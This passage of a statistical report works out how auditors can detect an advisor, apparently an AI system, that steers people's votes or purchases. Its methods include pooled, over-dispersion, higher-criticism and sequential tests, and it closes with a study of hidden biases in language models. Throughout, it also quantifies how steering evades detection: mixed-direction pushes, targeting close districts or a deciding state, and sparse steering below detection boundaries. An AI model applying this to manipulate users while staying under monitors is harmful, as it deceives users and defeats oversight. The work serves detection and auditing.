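In November 2026, the Democrat Jake Johnson led in Minnesota's 1st congressional district by 322 votes out of 326,179, according to unofficial figures in The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*. That is below the limit for an electorate of that size, which is a lead of about 1,420 votes. Moving 162 votes from Johnson to the Republican, Brad Finstad, would have reversed the result. If all voters had received the advice, a shift of 0.05 percentage points would have been enough, and a pooled test would have had only a 14% chance of detecting it.

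In a second US House race, in North Carolina's 5th district, the margin was just over 300 votes when Virginia Foxx, who was trailing, requested a recount (Greene, 2026, *How Do Election Recounts Work*). Smaller electorates can produce even smaller leads. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) lists a Texas state House race with a lead of seven votes, which four voters could have reversed by switching candidates. No statistical test of vote totals could detect steering on that scale.

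Such contests are a small minority. FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* counted 36 recounts in 6,929 statewide general elections. In 15 of those recounts, or about one in 460 elections, the initial margin was within 0.1%, which FairVote considers close enough for a recount to plausibly change the winner. The square-root limit is 0.1% in an electorate of about six million and wider in smaller states, so somewhat more than one in 460 statewide elections probably falls inside it.

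The distribution of margins gives another estimate. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that US election margins below ten percentage points are spread roughly evenly. If that holds down to the smallest margins, about one in 40 of these elections would be within the limit for an electorate of one million, and one in 400 for an electorate of 100 million.

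US presidential elections are more exposed than their size suggests, because a single state can decide the result. In *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, Geruso and Spears (2020) combined several election models and estimated a greater than 1 in 40 chance that 7,500 or fewer ballots in one state decide the presidency. A lead of 7,500 is about the square-root limit for a state with nine million voters. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 6 for 75,000 ballots or fewer, but steering on that scale in one state would be easy to detect under the assumptions here.

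An advisor who wanted to change a presidential election would also do better to concentrate on the deciding state. If the advisor steered all 150 million US voters equally, a nationwide test would reach 80% power at a shift of only 0.01 percentage points. In a deciding state with five million voters, that shift is worth about 510 votes. If the advisor steered only voters in that state, the advisor could gain about 2,800 votes there before a test on the state's results reached 80% power.

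## Pooling when receivers are pushed differently

In a legislature elected by district, extra votes matter only where the race is close. An advisor who wants party A to win more seats can push voters in close districts toward A and everyone else slightly toward party B. The pushes cancel in the total vote, so there is no net effect for the pooled test to detect, but A still wins more seats.

Suppose the one million voters live in 100 districts of 10,000 voters each. Ten districts are evenly split, and in the other 90 one side leads by 60% to 40%. Steering raises each voter's probability of voting for A by ε (half a percentage point) in the ten close districts and lowers it by ε/9 in the rest. A gains 500 votes in the close districts and loses 500 elsewhere.

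In each close district, the margin moves by 100 votes toward A. If the 10,000 voters choose independently, the margin has a standard deviation of 100 votes, so A's probability of winning rises from 50% to 84%. A then wins an expected 8.4 of the ten seats instead of five. In a safe district the margin moves by 11 votes, which is too few to change the result when the lead is 2,000.

### When the auditor knows which receivers matter

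A test on all one million votes has an average z of zero and a power of 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. But polls and past results usually show in advance which districts are close. An auditor who tests only the 100,000 votes in those districts gets an average z of 2 × 0.005 × √100,000, or about 3.2, and a power of 94%.

This is a special case of a weighted sum. The auditor gives each receiver i a weight w_i, multiplies it by the difference between the receiver's choice (1 for A, 0 for B) and the baseline, and adds up the results. If receiver i's shift is ε_i, and baselines are near 50%, then z averages

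2 × Σ w_i ε_i / √(Σ w_i²).

The plain sum gives everyone a weight of 1. Testing only the close districts means a weight of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The best weights are proportional to the shifts, 1 in the close districts and −1/9 elsewhere, and they raise the average z slightly, to 3.3.

The weights do not have to be exactly right. If the auditor singles out 20 districts as close and only 10 of them are, the average z falls to 2.0 and the power falls to 63%. But the auditor must choose the weights before seeing the votes, because trying many groupings until one looks suspicious requires a stricter threshold.

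Sometimes an auditor knows which characteristics might matter but not how. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in medicine, where researchers check observational studies against randomized trials. The two can agree on a treatment's average effect and still disagree badly about a small group of patients. The paper's test takes a list of patient characteristics and searches for any pattern of disagreement across them, counting only disagreements above a chosen size. With an empty list, it compares only the averages and can miss the small group. An auditor could apply the same idea with age, district or party in place of medical characteristics.

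### When the auditor does not know the directions

A shopping assistant might favor whichever product earns it more from a particular customer. An outsider could not then tell which customers it had pushed toward product A and which toward product B.

Suppose steering is equally likely to move each receiver's probability of A up to 50.5% or down to 49.5%. If the auditor sees one choice per receiver, the probability that any given choice is A is

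½ × 0.505 + ½ × 0.495 = 0.5,

which is exactly the baseline. Data from steered receivers then look the same as data from unsteered ones, however many receivers there are, and no test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate. The advisor may even send as many messages in favor of each product as it would have without steering.

The situation changes when the auditor sees two choices per receiver. Pushing a receiver toward either A or B makes it slightly more likely to pick that option twice, and raises the probability that its two choices agree from 50% to 50% + 2ε², or 50.005% in the example.

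Let p be a receiver's probability of choosing A, which may differ between receivers. *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan, 2025) gives the general rule that, with t choices from each receiver, the data depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t. One choice per receiver reveals only the average of p, which this kind of steering leaves unchanged. Two choices per receiver also reveal the average of p², and therefore how much p varies.

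### The over-dispersion test

With m choices per receiver, the auditor can compare every pair of choices that the same receiver made. The test works as follows:

1. Score each choice +1 for A and −1 for B, and multiply the two scores in each pair. The product is +1 if the choices agree and −1 if they differ.
2. Without steering, each product averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Products of different pairs are uncorrelated.
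3. With steering, a receiver's average score is +2ε or −2ε, depending on the direction. The product averages 4ε² either way, because squaring removes the sign.
4. Each receiver supplies m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so n receivers supply nm(m − 1)/2. The sum of the products averages 4ε² times this number, and its standard deviation is the square root of this number.

Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

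z = 4ε² × √(nm(m − 1)/2) = ε² × √(8nm(m − 1)).

The sum is large when many receivers have lopsided records in either direction. The test therefore measures *over-dispersion*, meaning more variation between receivers than chance would produce. The table shows its power for one million receivers and a shift of half a percentage point.

| Choices per receiver | Total choices | Average z | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
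|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | none | 5% |
| 2 | 2 million | 0.1 | 6% |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.7 | 17% |
| 36 | 36 million | 2.5 | 81% |
| 100 | 100 million | 7.0 | over 99.99% |

The auditor needs about 36 choices per receiver, or 36 million in all, compared with 62,000 if every receiver were pushed in the same direction. The auditor needs so many because steering raises the variance of the number of A choices in a 36-choice record only from 9 to about 9.03.

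Someone who makes 47 payments a month reaches 36 in under a month, so a payment company might have enough data. Voting records are less useful, because a secret ballot prevents the auditor from linking one person's votes across elections.

Following fewer people for longer also helps. With 100,000 receivers, the auditor needs 112 choices from each, or about 11 million in all. The pooled test's power depends only on the total number of choices, not on how many people make them.

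Adding receivers improves the over-dispersion test slowly. Solving the formula for the shift that gives 80% power yields

ε = √(2.487 / √(8nm(m − 1))).

For fixed m, the detectable shift falls only as n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as many receivers, compared with four times for the pooled test. Kania and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, unless the number of choices per receiver is very large.

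An advisor can push receivers much harder before detection becomes likely if it pushes them in mixed directions rather than a common one. With 12 choices from each of a million receivers, the over-dispersion test reaches 80% power to detect mixed shifts of 0.87 percentage points. If the shifts had a common direction, the pooled test would reach 80% power at 0.036 points with the same number of choices.

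An auditor who does not know which kind of steering to expect can run both tests, each at half the usual false-alarm rate. Kania and colleagues show that this combination is close to the best possible. Detecting a common push then takes about 78,000 choices, a modest increase from 62,000.

### Receivers also differ without steering

People have different tastes, so their choices are over-dispersed even when nobody steers them. The coin-flippers described earlier also differed from one another without being steered. If unsteered receivers' probabilities of choosing A varied around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the over-dispersion test would give the same result as in the example, and real preferences vary far more than that.

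The test can also raise false alarms when the choice in question is rare. Kania and colleagues reanalyzed 42 studies of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to test whether the heart attack rate was the same in all of them. The standard over-dispersion test, Cochran's chi-squared test, gave p-values that rounded to zero for both the treated and control groups. Correcting for bias raised the p-values to 0.062 and 0.285, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. An auditor studying purchases of an unpopular product could get a similar false alarm.

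Comparing each receiver's choices under two conditions, such as with and without the advice, works better because personal taste affects both and largely cancels out.

### Finding employers who discriminate

Research on hiring discrimination uses this kind of comparison. Researchers send fictitious applications to real job openings, with names that suggest a particular race or sex, and record which ones get callbacks. The employer corresponds to the receiver, and the gap between the employer's callback rates for the two groups corresponds to the per-person shift. Kline and Walters (2020) reanalyzed three such experiments in *Reasonable Doubt*.

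| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap across jobs | Minimum share of jobs that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Boston and Chicago | 1,112 | 4 | 3.1 points | 8.2 points | 13% against Black applicants |
| Race, US college graduates | 2,305 | 4 | 2.6 points | 10.2 points | 17% against Black applicants |
| Sex, Mexico City | 802 | 8 | 3.0 points | 17.9 points | 19% against men, 9% against women |

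Four applications reveal very little about one employer, but pooling pairs of applications across employers shows how much employers differ. Let p_B and p_W be an employer's callback rates for Black and white applicants. The average of p_B² across employers is the probability that an employer calls back both of two Black applicants, which can be estimated directly from the data. The same goes for p_W², and the average of p_B × p_W is the probability that an employer calls back both a given Black applicant and a given white applicant. These three averages give the average of (p_B − p_W)², which does not depend on the direction of the gap. The calculation needs at least two applications from each group, for the same reason that the over-dispersion test needs two choices.

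The minimum shares come from comparing callback patterns with those that would occur without discrimination. Each employer received applications from two white and two Black applicants. If race played no part, one-sixth of the employers that called back exactly two applicants would call back both white applicants, one-sixth both Black applicants, and two-thirds one of each. The larger the departure from these proportions, the more employers must be discriminating. In the Boston and Chicago data, the minimum share is 38% of the jobs with two callbacks. Combining the information from all jobs raises the minimum to 44%.

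In the Mexico City experiment, women received more callbacks than men overall, yet Kline and Walters estimate that at least 9% of jobs discriminated against women. An auditor who tested only the average gap would have found only the bias against men.

Identifying which employers discriminate is harder. Kline and Walters estimate that, in the experiment with college graduates, at least 85% of the employers who called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. When they fitted a simpler model with only two types of employer to the same data, the estimate was 62%, so it depends heavily on the assumptions.

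They also used the simpler model to estimate how well a regulator could detect discrimination with ten applications per job. If the regulator investigated only employers with at least an 80% probability of discriminating, it would catch about 7.5% of those who discriminate and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the rest. About 17% of employers discriminate in this model, so nearly nine in ten investigations would be justified.

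These experiments succeed with so few applications because the gaps are large. The standard deviations of the gaps are 16 to 36 times the half-point shift in our example, and z grows with the square of the shift. The method also assumes that employers treat each application independently. Kline and Walters found no sign that callbacks depended on the other applications to the same job, but they expect the assumption to fail if an employer receives many more applications.

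### Steering only a few receivers

In the college-graduate data, most employers barely discriminate and a few do so heavily. An advisor might likewise leave most receivers alone and push a few hard. To look for this, the auditor can score each receiver by the number of standard deviations by which their A choices exceed half. A steered receiver's score averages μ = 2ε√m. For example, a receiver who makes 100 choices and is pushed from 50% to 60% has an average score of 2.

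The auditor can combine the scores in three simple ways: add them up (the pooled test), add up their squares (the over-dispersion test in another form), or look only at the highest score (the maximum test). Among one million unsteered receivers, the highest score exceeds 5.3 about 5% of the time, so the maximum test uses 5.3 as its threshold. The table shows the power of each test, treating the scores as normally distributed.

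| Receivers steered, out of one million | Average score of those steered | Sum | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, toward A | 0.0025 | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| All, in random directions | +0.06 or −0.06 | 5% | 81% | 5% |
| 1,000, toward A | 2 | 64% | 88% | 39% |
| 10, toward A | 4 | 5% | 6% | 64% |

The sum of the receivers' scores works best when all receivers move slightly in the same direction, and the sum of squared scores works best when many move in unknown directions. The maximum score works best when very few receivers move a lot, because the chance variation in a sum of a million scores would hide their movement.

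*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) proves where the best test changes when the directions are unknown. As the number of receivers, n, grows, the sum of squares is essentially the best test if at least about √n receivers are steered, and the maximum is the best if at most about n^(1/4) are. For a million receivers, these thresholds are about 1,000 and 32. To detect a single steered receiver among a million, the sum of squares needs that receiver's score to be on the order of 32, whereas the maximum needs about 5.3. Between 32 and 1,000 steered receivers, both tests can fail when a better one would succeed.

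### The detection boundary

How hard must an advisor push a small group before any test can find it? Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, study a model in which most scores follow the standard normal distribution and a small share has its average raised to μ. They write the share and the average in terms of n:

share steered = n^(−b), with b between ½ and 1,

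μ = √(2r ln n), with r between 0 and 1.

A larger b means fewer steered receivers, and a larger r means a stronger push on each. Fewer than √n receivers are steered, too few to detect from the total. The average μ is below √(2 ln n), roughly the highest score that chance produces among n unsteered receivers, so individual steered receivers do not stand out either.

The *detection boundary* is the value of r that separates detectable from undetectable steering. It has two branches:

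- r = b − ½, if b is between ½ and ¾;
- r = (1 − √(1 − b))², if b is between ¾ and 1.

Above the boundary, the best test's two error probabilities both approach zero as n grows. Below it, the sum of the two error probabilities approaches 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. The mathematician Yuri Ingster first derived this boundary. The table applies it to one million receivers. The last column assumes that steering raises a receiver's probability of A from 50% to 60%.

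| Receivers steered | b | r at the boundary | μ at the boundary | Choices needed per receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 115 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 173 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 3.1 | 242 |

With the half-point shift in the main example, 100 steered receivers would each need to make about 46,000 choices to reach the boundary. An advisor who pushes a few people weakly is practically safe from detection, though such steering changes very little.

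The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, and a million scores are not always enough for it to apply. Donoho and Jin calculate one case with √n steered receivers and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary. The evidence at the best threshold averages 1.6 standard deviations with a million scores and 2.3 with ten billion. Both are below the level their test typically reaches by chance.

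When steered receivers respond to different degrees, detection depends most on those who respond most. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the theory to unequal effects and shows that, when the shifts vary in a fixed proportion to one another, the largest shift determines the detection boundary.

Steering is also harder to detect when each receiver makes only a few choices between two options. Among one million unsteered receivers who each make ten choices, about 977 pick A every time, with a standard deviation of 31. An advisor who made 30 other receivers always pick A would raise that count by less than one standard deviation. If everyone made 20 choices, only about one unsteered receiver would pick A every time, and the 30 would be obvious. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (2013) proves a general version. If fewer than about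 √n of n receivers are affected and each makes far fewer than ln n choices, every test becomes powerless as n grows, however strong the effect. For a million receivers, ln n is about 14.

### Higher criticism

A likelihood ratio test can reach the detection boundary only if the auditor knows how many receivers are steered and how strongly, whereas *higher criticism* reaches it without that knowledge.

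The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is delighted to find 11 of them significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the excess in standard deviations, which here gives

(11 − 12.5) / √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.4.

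A value of 2 or more would suggest that the body of tests as a whole contained something real.

Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of n receivers and sorts them from smallest to largest. If p_(i) is the i-th smallest, the higher criticism statistic is the largest value of

√n × (i/n − p_(i)) / √(p_(i)(1 − p_(i))),

usually taken over the smaller half of the p-values. Suppose an auditor has p-values for 1,000 receivers and counts how many fall below five levels.

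| Level | Expected by chance | Observed | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 112 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 62 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

The statistic is at least 3.6. The threshold has to be higher than Tukey's 2 because the auditor takes the largest of many values. In simulations by Donoho and Jin, a version of the test that excludes p-values below 1/n exceeded 3.17 in 5% of samples of 1,000 with no effect, so the auditor would report steering. Tukey's original statistic, which uses only the 5% level, would have been below 2. The maximum test would have required a single p-value below 0.00005, and there might well have been none.

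Higher criticism also performs well in larger samples. Donoho and Jin simulated one million scores, with 1,000 of them averaging 2, and the statistic's values with and without the effect were well separated. The maximum test has only 39% power in that case. Higher criticism loses this advantage when very few receivers are steered. Donoho and Jin prove that the two tests have the same detection boundary when b is at least ¾, which means about 32 or fewer steered receivers in a million. If ten steered receivers average 4, only about three scores exceed 4.75, and chance alone would produce one. Higher criticism gains little from so small an excess, so the auditor does about as well by looking only at the highest score.

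Detecting steering this way does not identify who was steered. If 1,000 steered receivers have an average score of 2, about 23 of them score above 4, but so do about 32 unsteered receivers. An auditor could be confident that someone was being steered and still be wrong more often than right when accusing the advisor of steering any particular person who scored above 4.

### Undetected differences can distort an average

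Researchers often test whether people differ and, if they find no significant difference, summarize everyone with one pooled estimate. Raiola and Salish, in *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity*, show why this can go wrong. They study panel data, in which N units are observed over T periods, and ask when standard tests can detect that M of the units respond differently from the rest. The smallest detectable difference is proportional to

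N^(1/4) / √(MT).

When M is a fixed share of N, this gives the same N^(−1/4) as the over-dispersion test. But if M is much larger than √N, a difference can shift the pooled estimate by more than its standard error and still be too small for these tests to detect.

Suppose steering pushes 100,000 of the million receivers toward A by a quarter of a percentage point, and everyone makes 100 choices. The over-dispersion test has an average z of 0.18 and a power of 7%, so the auditor would probably conclude that all receivers behave alike. The pooled share of A would be too high by 0.025 percentage points, which is five times its standard error. If the auditor used that share to estimate how a typical receiver behaves, the confidence interval would almost certainly exclude the true value, because 90% of receivers have not moved.

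The pooled share would still correctly estimate the average across all receivers, since everyone makes the same number of choices. But if the steered receivers also used the advice most, and so made more choices than others, they would get too much weight, and the pooled share would overstate the average as well.

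## Many receivers, many suspected aims and repeated looks

So far, this report has mostly assumed that the auditor runs one test, chosen in advance, on one set of data. A real auditor might test every receiver separately, suspect many different aims, or check the results every week as data arrive. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the auditor has to demand stronger evidence. A long list of suspected aims raises that requirement only modestly, but testing receivers one by one has almost no chance of detecting steering spread thinly across them.

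### Testing every receiver

An auditor who tests one million unsteered receivers at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 50,000 false alarms. Even eight independent tests at that rate have a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of at least one false alarm, an example from *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026).

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If the auditor runs k tests at a rate of α/k each, the chance of any false alarm is at most k × α/k = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

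With one million receivers, each test gets a false-alarm rate of 0.05/1,000,000, and the threshold rises from 1.645 standard deviations to 5.33. For 80% power to detect a shift of half a percentage point in a given receiver, the auditor needs

(5.33 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.000025 ≈ 380,000 choices

from that receiver. This is only about six times the 62,000 needed for a single test, but a consumer who makes 47 payments a month would take more than 670 years to supply them.

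### Allowing some false discoveries

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. Instead of limiting the chance of even one false alarm, the auditor limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of reported results that are false. To hold it at q, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Sort the k p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q/k.
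3. Report the i receivers with the smallest p-values.

With a million receivers and q at 5%, a receiver who stands out alone needs a p-value below 0.00000005, as with Bonferroni. But if 100,000 receivers stand out together, each needs only a p-value below 0.005.

This removes most of the penalty for running many tests. If all one million receivers were steered, the auditor could identify 80% of them with about 67,000 choices each, instead of 380,000. But no correction can bring the number much below the 62,000 that a single test requires, because each person's record still varies by chance. After a year of payments, a steered receiver's score averages only 0.24 standard deviations above chance, and the auditor would have a more than 80% chance of reporting nobody, even though everyone was steered. A pooled test on the same 564 million choices would have an average z of 237.

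When few receivers are steered, uncorrected tests produce mostly false accusations. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Supplement to "Reasonable Doubt"*, show that if a share π of employers discriminate, the false share of a test's accusations is at least

α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + π).

If one receiver in 1,000 is steered and α is 5%, at least 98% of accusations are false, even if the test detects every steered receiver. A stricter p-value cutoff may not be enough. In *Audits as Evidence* (2019), Kline and Walters calculate that a regulator who investigated every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would mostly investigate employers who did not discriminate, even though 17% of employers in their model discriminate. With the 80% probability cutoff described earlier, at most 20% of investigations are mistaken if the model is right.

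The appropriate standard depends on how serious a mistake would be. Schultzberg argues that false discovery control suits genetics, where researchers expect many real effects and can tolerate some errors among them, but not decisions that each have serious consequences. A public accusation of steering is such a decision, but an auditor could reasonably use this looser standard to list receivers for further study.

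### Is anyone steered, or who is?

An auditor who wants to know only whether anyone is steered needs much less data than one who wants to know who is. If all million receivers are steered, about 4,500 choices per receiver, or 4.5 billion in all, give an 80% chance of at least one positive result. This holds even with the Bonferroni correction, because a million receivers provide so many chances. The auditor needs far fewer choices if they combine the p-values into one test.

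Ronald Fisher's method adds up their logarithms. If there is no steering and the p-values p₁ to p_k are independent, then

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2k. A much larger total is evidence that at least one receiver is steered. Very small p-values have large logarithms, so a few of them can dominate the total.

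Samuel Stouffer's method first converts each p-value to the score z_i that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. For example, a p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.645. The combined score is

(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k,

which follows the standard normal distribution if there is no steering. If each receiver makes m choices and steering pushes everyone toward A, each z_i averages 2ε√m, so the combined score averages 2ε√(mk). This is the pooled test again. If receivers make different numbers of choices, the auditor should weight each score by the square root of that number.

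The table compares the methods on two sets of ten p-values.

| Ten p-values | Smallest p-value after Bonferroni | Fisher's combined p-value | Stouffer's combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| One of 0.00001, nine of 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.089 |

Stouffer's method works best when every receiver shows a little evidence, and Bonferroni when one receiver shows a lot. Fisher's method is a compromise between them, but it needs about 23% more data than Stouffer's to detect very weak steering in a common direction. Higher criticism, described earlier, suits cases where a small minority of receivers is moderately affected.

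### A list of suspected aims

An auditor may also have many theories about what the advisor wants. The advisor might favor A among women and B among men, or favor A only in rural areas. Each theory assigns a weight to each receiver, so the auditor can test all the theories on the same pooled data. With K theories and a Bonferroni correction, the data needed to detect a half-point shift along the true one are as follows.

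| Suspected aims | Threshold for each test | Choices needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 62,000 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 117,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 224,000 |
| 1 million | 5.33 | 380,000 |
| 1 trillion | 7.44 | 690,000 |

Testing for a million suspected aims takes about six times as much data as testing for one. The calculation is the same as for a million receivers, but here all the receivers supply the data, so the 380,000 choices needed are easy to collect. The amount of data needed rises slowly with the number of aims because the tails of the normal distribution thin out so fast that a slightly higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer. If the aims overlap, as they would on most lists, even less data is needed.

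Schultzberg points out that a false positive matters only if it can lead to the wrong decision, so some checks need no correction. Suppose an auditor will accuse the advisor only if the result for at least one of two aims is significant and the data also pass ten quality checks. The quality checks can only prevent an accusation, so the auditor should divide the 5% significance threshold by two, not by twelve.

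Even a modest penalty can matter when data are limited. In the earlier example of steering in ten close districts, an auditor who knew which districts to test had 94% power. If the auditor has to search 1,000 possible groups of districts, the threshold rises to 3.89 and the power falls to 23%. The auditor can't get more votes from the same election, so they would have to wait for later ones. If the advisor steered the same districts each time, pooling three elections would restore the power to 94%. Searching all 17 trillion ways of choosing ten districts from 100 would reduce the power in one election to almost nothing.

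### An aim that could point anywhere

If the auditor cannot list the aims, the sample size needed depends on how many dimensions the steering could have. Suppose each of n receivers makes one choice in each of d contests, and steering shifts the probability of choosing A in contest j by ε_j, which may be positive or negative. To keep the total strength fixed, let the squares of the ε_j add up to ε², with ε still 0.005. Steering could then produce a shift of 0.5 percentage points in one contest, or 0.05 points in each of 100.

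1. In each contest, the auditor calculates the pooled test's score, z_j. It averages 2ε_j√n and has a variance of 1.
2. If the auditor knows the pattern of shifts, the best weighted sum of the scores has an average z of 2ε√n. This takes 62,000 receivers, however many contests there are.
3. If the auditor doesn't know the pattern, squaring the scores removes their signs. Without steering, the sum of the d squares averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d).
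4. Steering raises the average by 4nε².
5. For 80% power, this increase has to be about 2.487 standard deviations, so 4nε² ≈ 2.487 × √(2d).

Solving for n gives 2.487 × √(2d) / (4ε²), compared with 2.487² / (4ε²) for a known pattern. The ratio is √(2d)/2.487, or about 0.57√d. The approximation is rough for small d, so the table uses the exact distribution.

| Contests | Receivers needed | Compared with a known pattern |
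|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 160,000 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 410,000 | 6.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 19 times |
| 10,000 | 3.6 million | 58 times |

The over-dispersion test is an extreme case. It treats each receiver as a separate dimension because any of them could be pushed either way. With a million dimensions, the formula gives a factor of about 570, which is why that test needed about 36 million choices instead of 62,000.

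With 1,000 contests, an auditor with a list of a million aims needs only a third as many receivers as one with no list, but the list must include an aim close to the real one. If the closest entry has a correlation of 0.7 with the true pattern, the average z falls by 30% and the auditor needs twice as much data. In the close-district example, the sum of squares over all 100 districts has about 20% power, almost as much as searching a list of 1,000 groups that includes the right one.

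### Repeated looks at incoming data

An auditor who monitors an advisor will want to check the data as they come in and stop as soon as the result is significant. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm if the auditor applies the ordinary 5% threshold at equally spaced checks.

| Looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 21% |
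| 100 | about 30% |

The chance of a false positive grows more slowly with repeated looks than with independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier data, but it never stops growing. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that someone who keeps collecting data and checking an ordinary p-value is typically certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no effect. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

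If the auditor knows roughly how much data will arrive, *alpha spending* solves the problem. The auditor treats the 5% as a budget and decides in advance how much of it to spend by each stage. A common schedule, based on work by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, spends very little early on. By the time a share t of the planned data has arrived, the auditor has spent

2 × (1 − Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a total of 5%, this is 0.009% after a quarter of the data, 0.56% after half and 2.4% after three-quarters. Only overwhelming evidence can stop the test early, but the final threshold is close to that of a single test, so the maximum sample size rises by only a few percent.

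Tests with planned looks like these are called group sequential tests and are standard in clinical trials. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes spending schedules as heuristics and looks for optimal designs instead. Any such design works only if the auditor follows it. *Let Them Peek* (2026), which adapts these tests to online experiments, suggests delegating the procedure to an agent so that the statistical guarantees hold in practice.

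### Tests that are valid whenever the auditor stops

An auditor with no planned end date can use *e-values*, statistics that are never negative and average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. One can think of an e-value as the winnings from a series of fair bets.

Suppose the auditor starts with $1 and bets on steering toward A. Each choice of A multiplies the money by 1.01, and each choice of B multiplies it by 0.99. Without steering, the average stays at $1 however long the betting lasts, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check after every choice, report steering if the money reaches $20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

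With steering, the money tends to grow, reaching $20 within about 45,000 choices half the time and within about 86,000 choices 80% of the time. The ordinary test reaches 80% power at 62,000 choices, so an auditor who wants to be free to stop at any time must allow for about 39% more data at that power, but will often finish sooner.

The saving can be larger if the auditor also stops when steering looks unlikely. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. A test with a fixed sample size takes 280 flips. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which can stop in favor of either hypothesis, takes about 139 on average. But if the coin lands heads 55% of the time, Wald's test takes about 235 on average.

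These bets assume the auditor knows the size of the shift. Methods for an unknown shift need more data for the same power. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), an ordinary test has 95% power with 2,676 observations, while an anytime-valid test used only once, at the same point, has 73%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) compares sample sizes for more than 40,000 commercial experiments. The always-valid test sometimes finished earlier than a fixed test designed for exactly the right effect, but could also take two to three times as long. When the designers of the fixed test misjudged the effect by 30% or 50%, the always-valid test was typically much shorter.

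E-values are also easy to combine. If receivers are independent, the auditor can multiply their e-values, which works like pooling. The auditor can also average them, which is valid even when receivers influence one another. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compared these methods on 250 simulated streams of data. The product detected the problem fastest when 75% of the streams were abnormal. When very few were abnormal, the average and a Bonferroni test detected it quickly. The product had not detected it after 1,000 steps, because the normal streams kept reducing the product. Giving the product and the average equal weight did nearly as well as the better method in both cases.

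### A working case: *Biases in the Blind Spot*

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods to look for factors that change a language model's decisions but do not appear in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

The researchers used another language model to suggest possible biases instead of starting with a list of suspected ones. For each task, they sorted the applications into ten clusters and took three from each. They showed the model only these 30 applications, without the decisions, and asked which features might influence a decision. They then removed duplicates and features that they could not vary cleanly.

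| Task | Candidate factors generated | Factors kept for testing | Applications available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 260 | 90 | 1,336 |
| Loans | 256 | 152 | 2,500 |
| University admissions | 131 | 79 | 1,500 |

For each factor, a language model wrote two versions of an application, such as one with a male name and one with a female name. The test used only the pairs in which the decision changed. Without bias, these pairs should favor each version equally often.

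Arcuschin and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for the four to six stages at which they checked the data. They also dropped factors that had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. Their formula gives the cumulative false-alarm rate allowed by each stage, but they used it as the cutoff for that stage's p-value. This can raise the overall false-alarm rate somewhat above the target, but never to more than twice the target.

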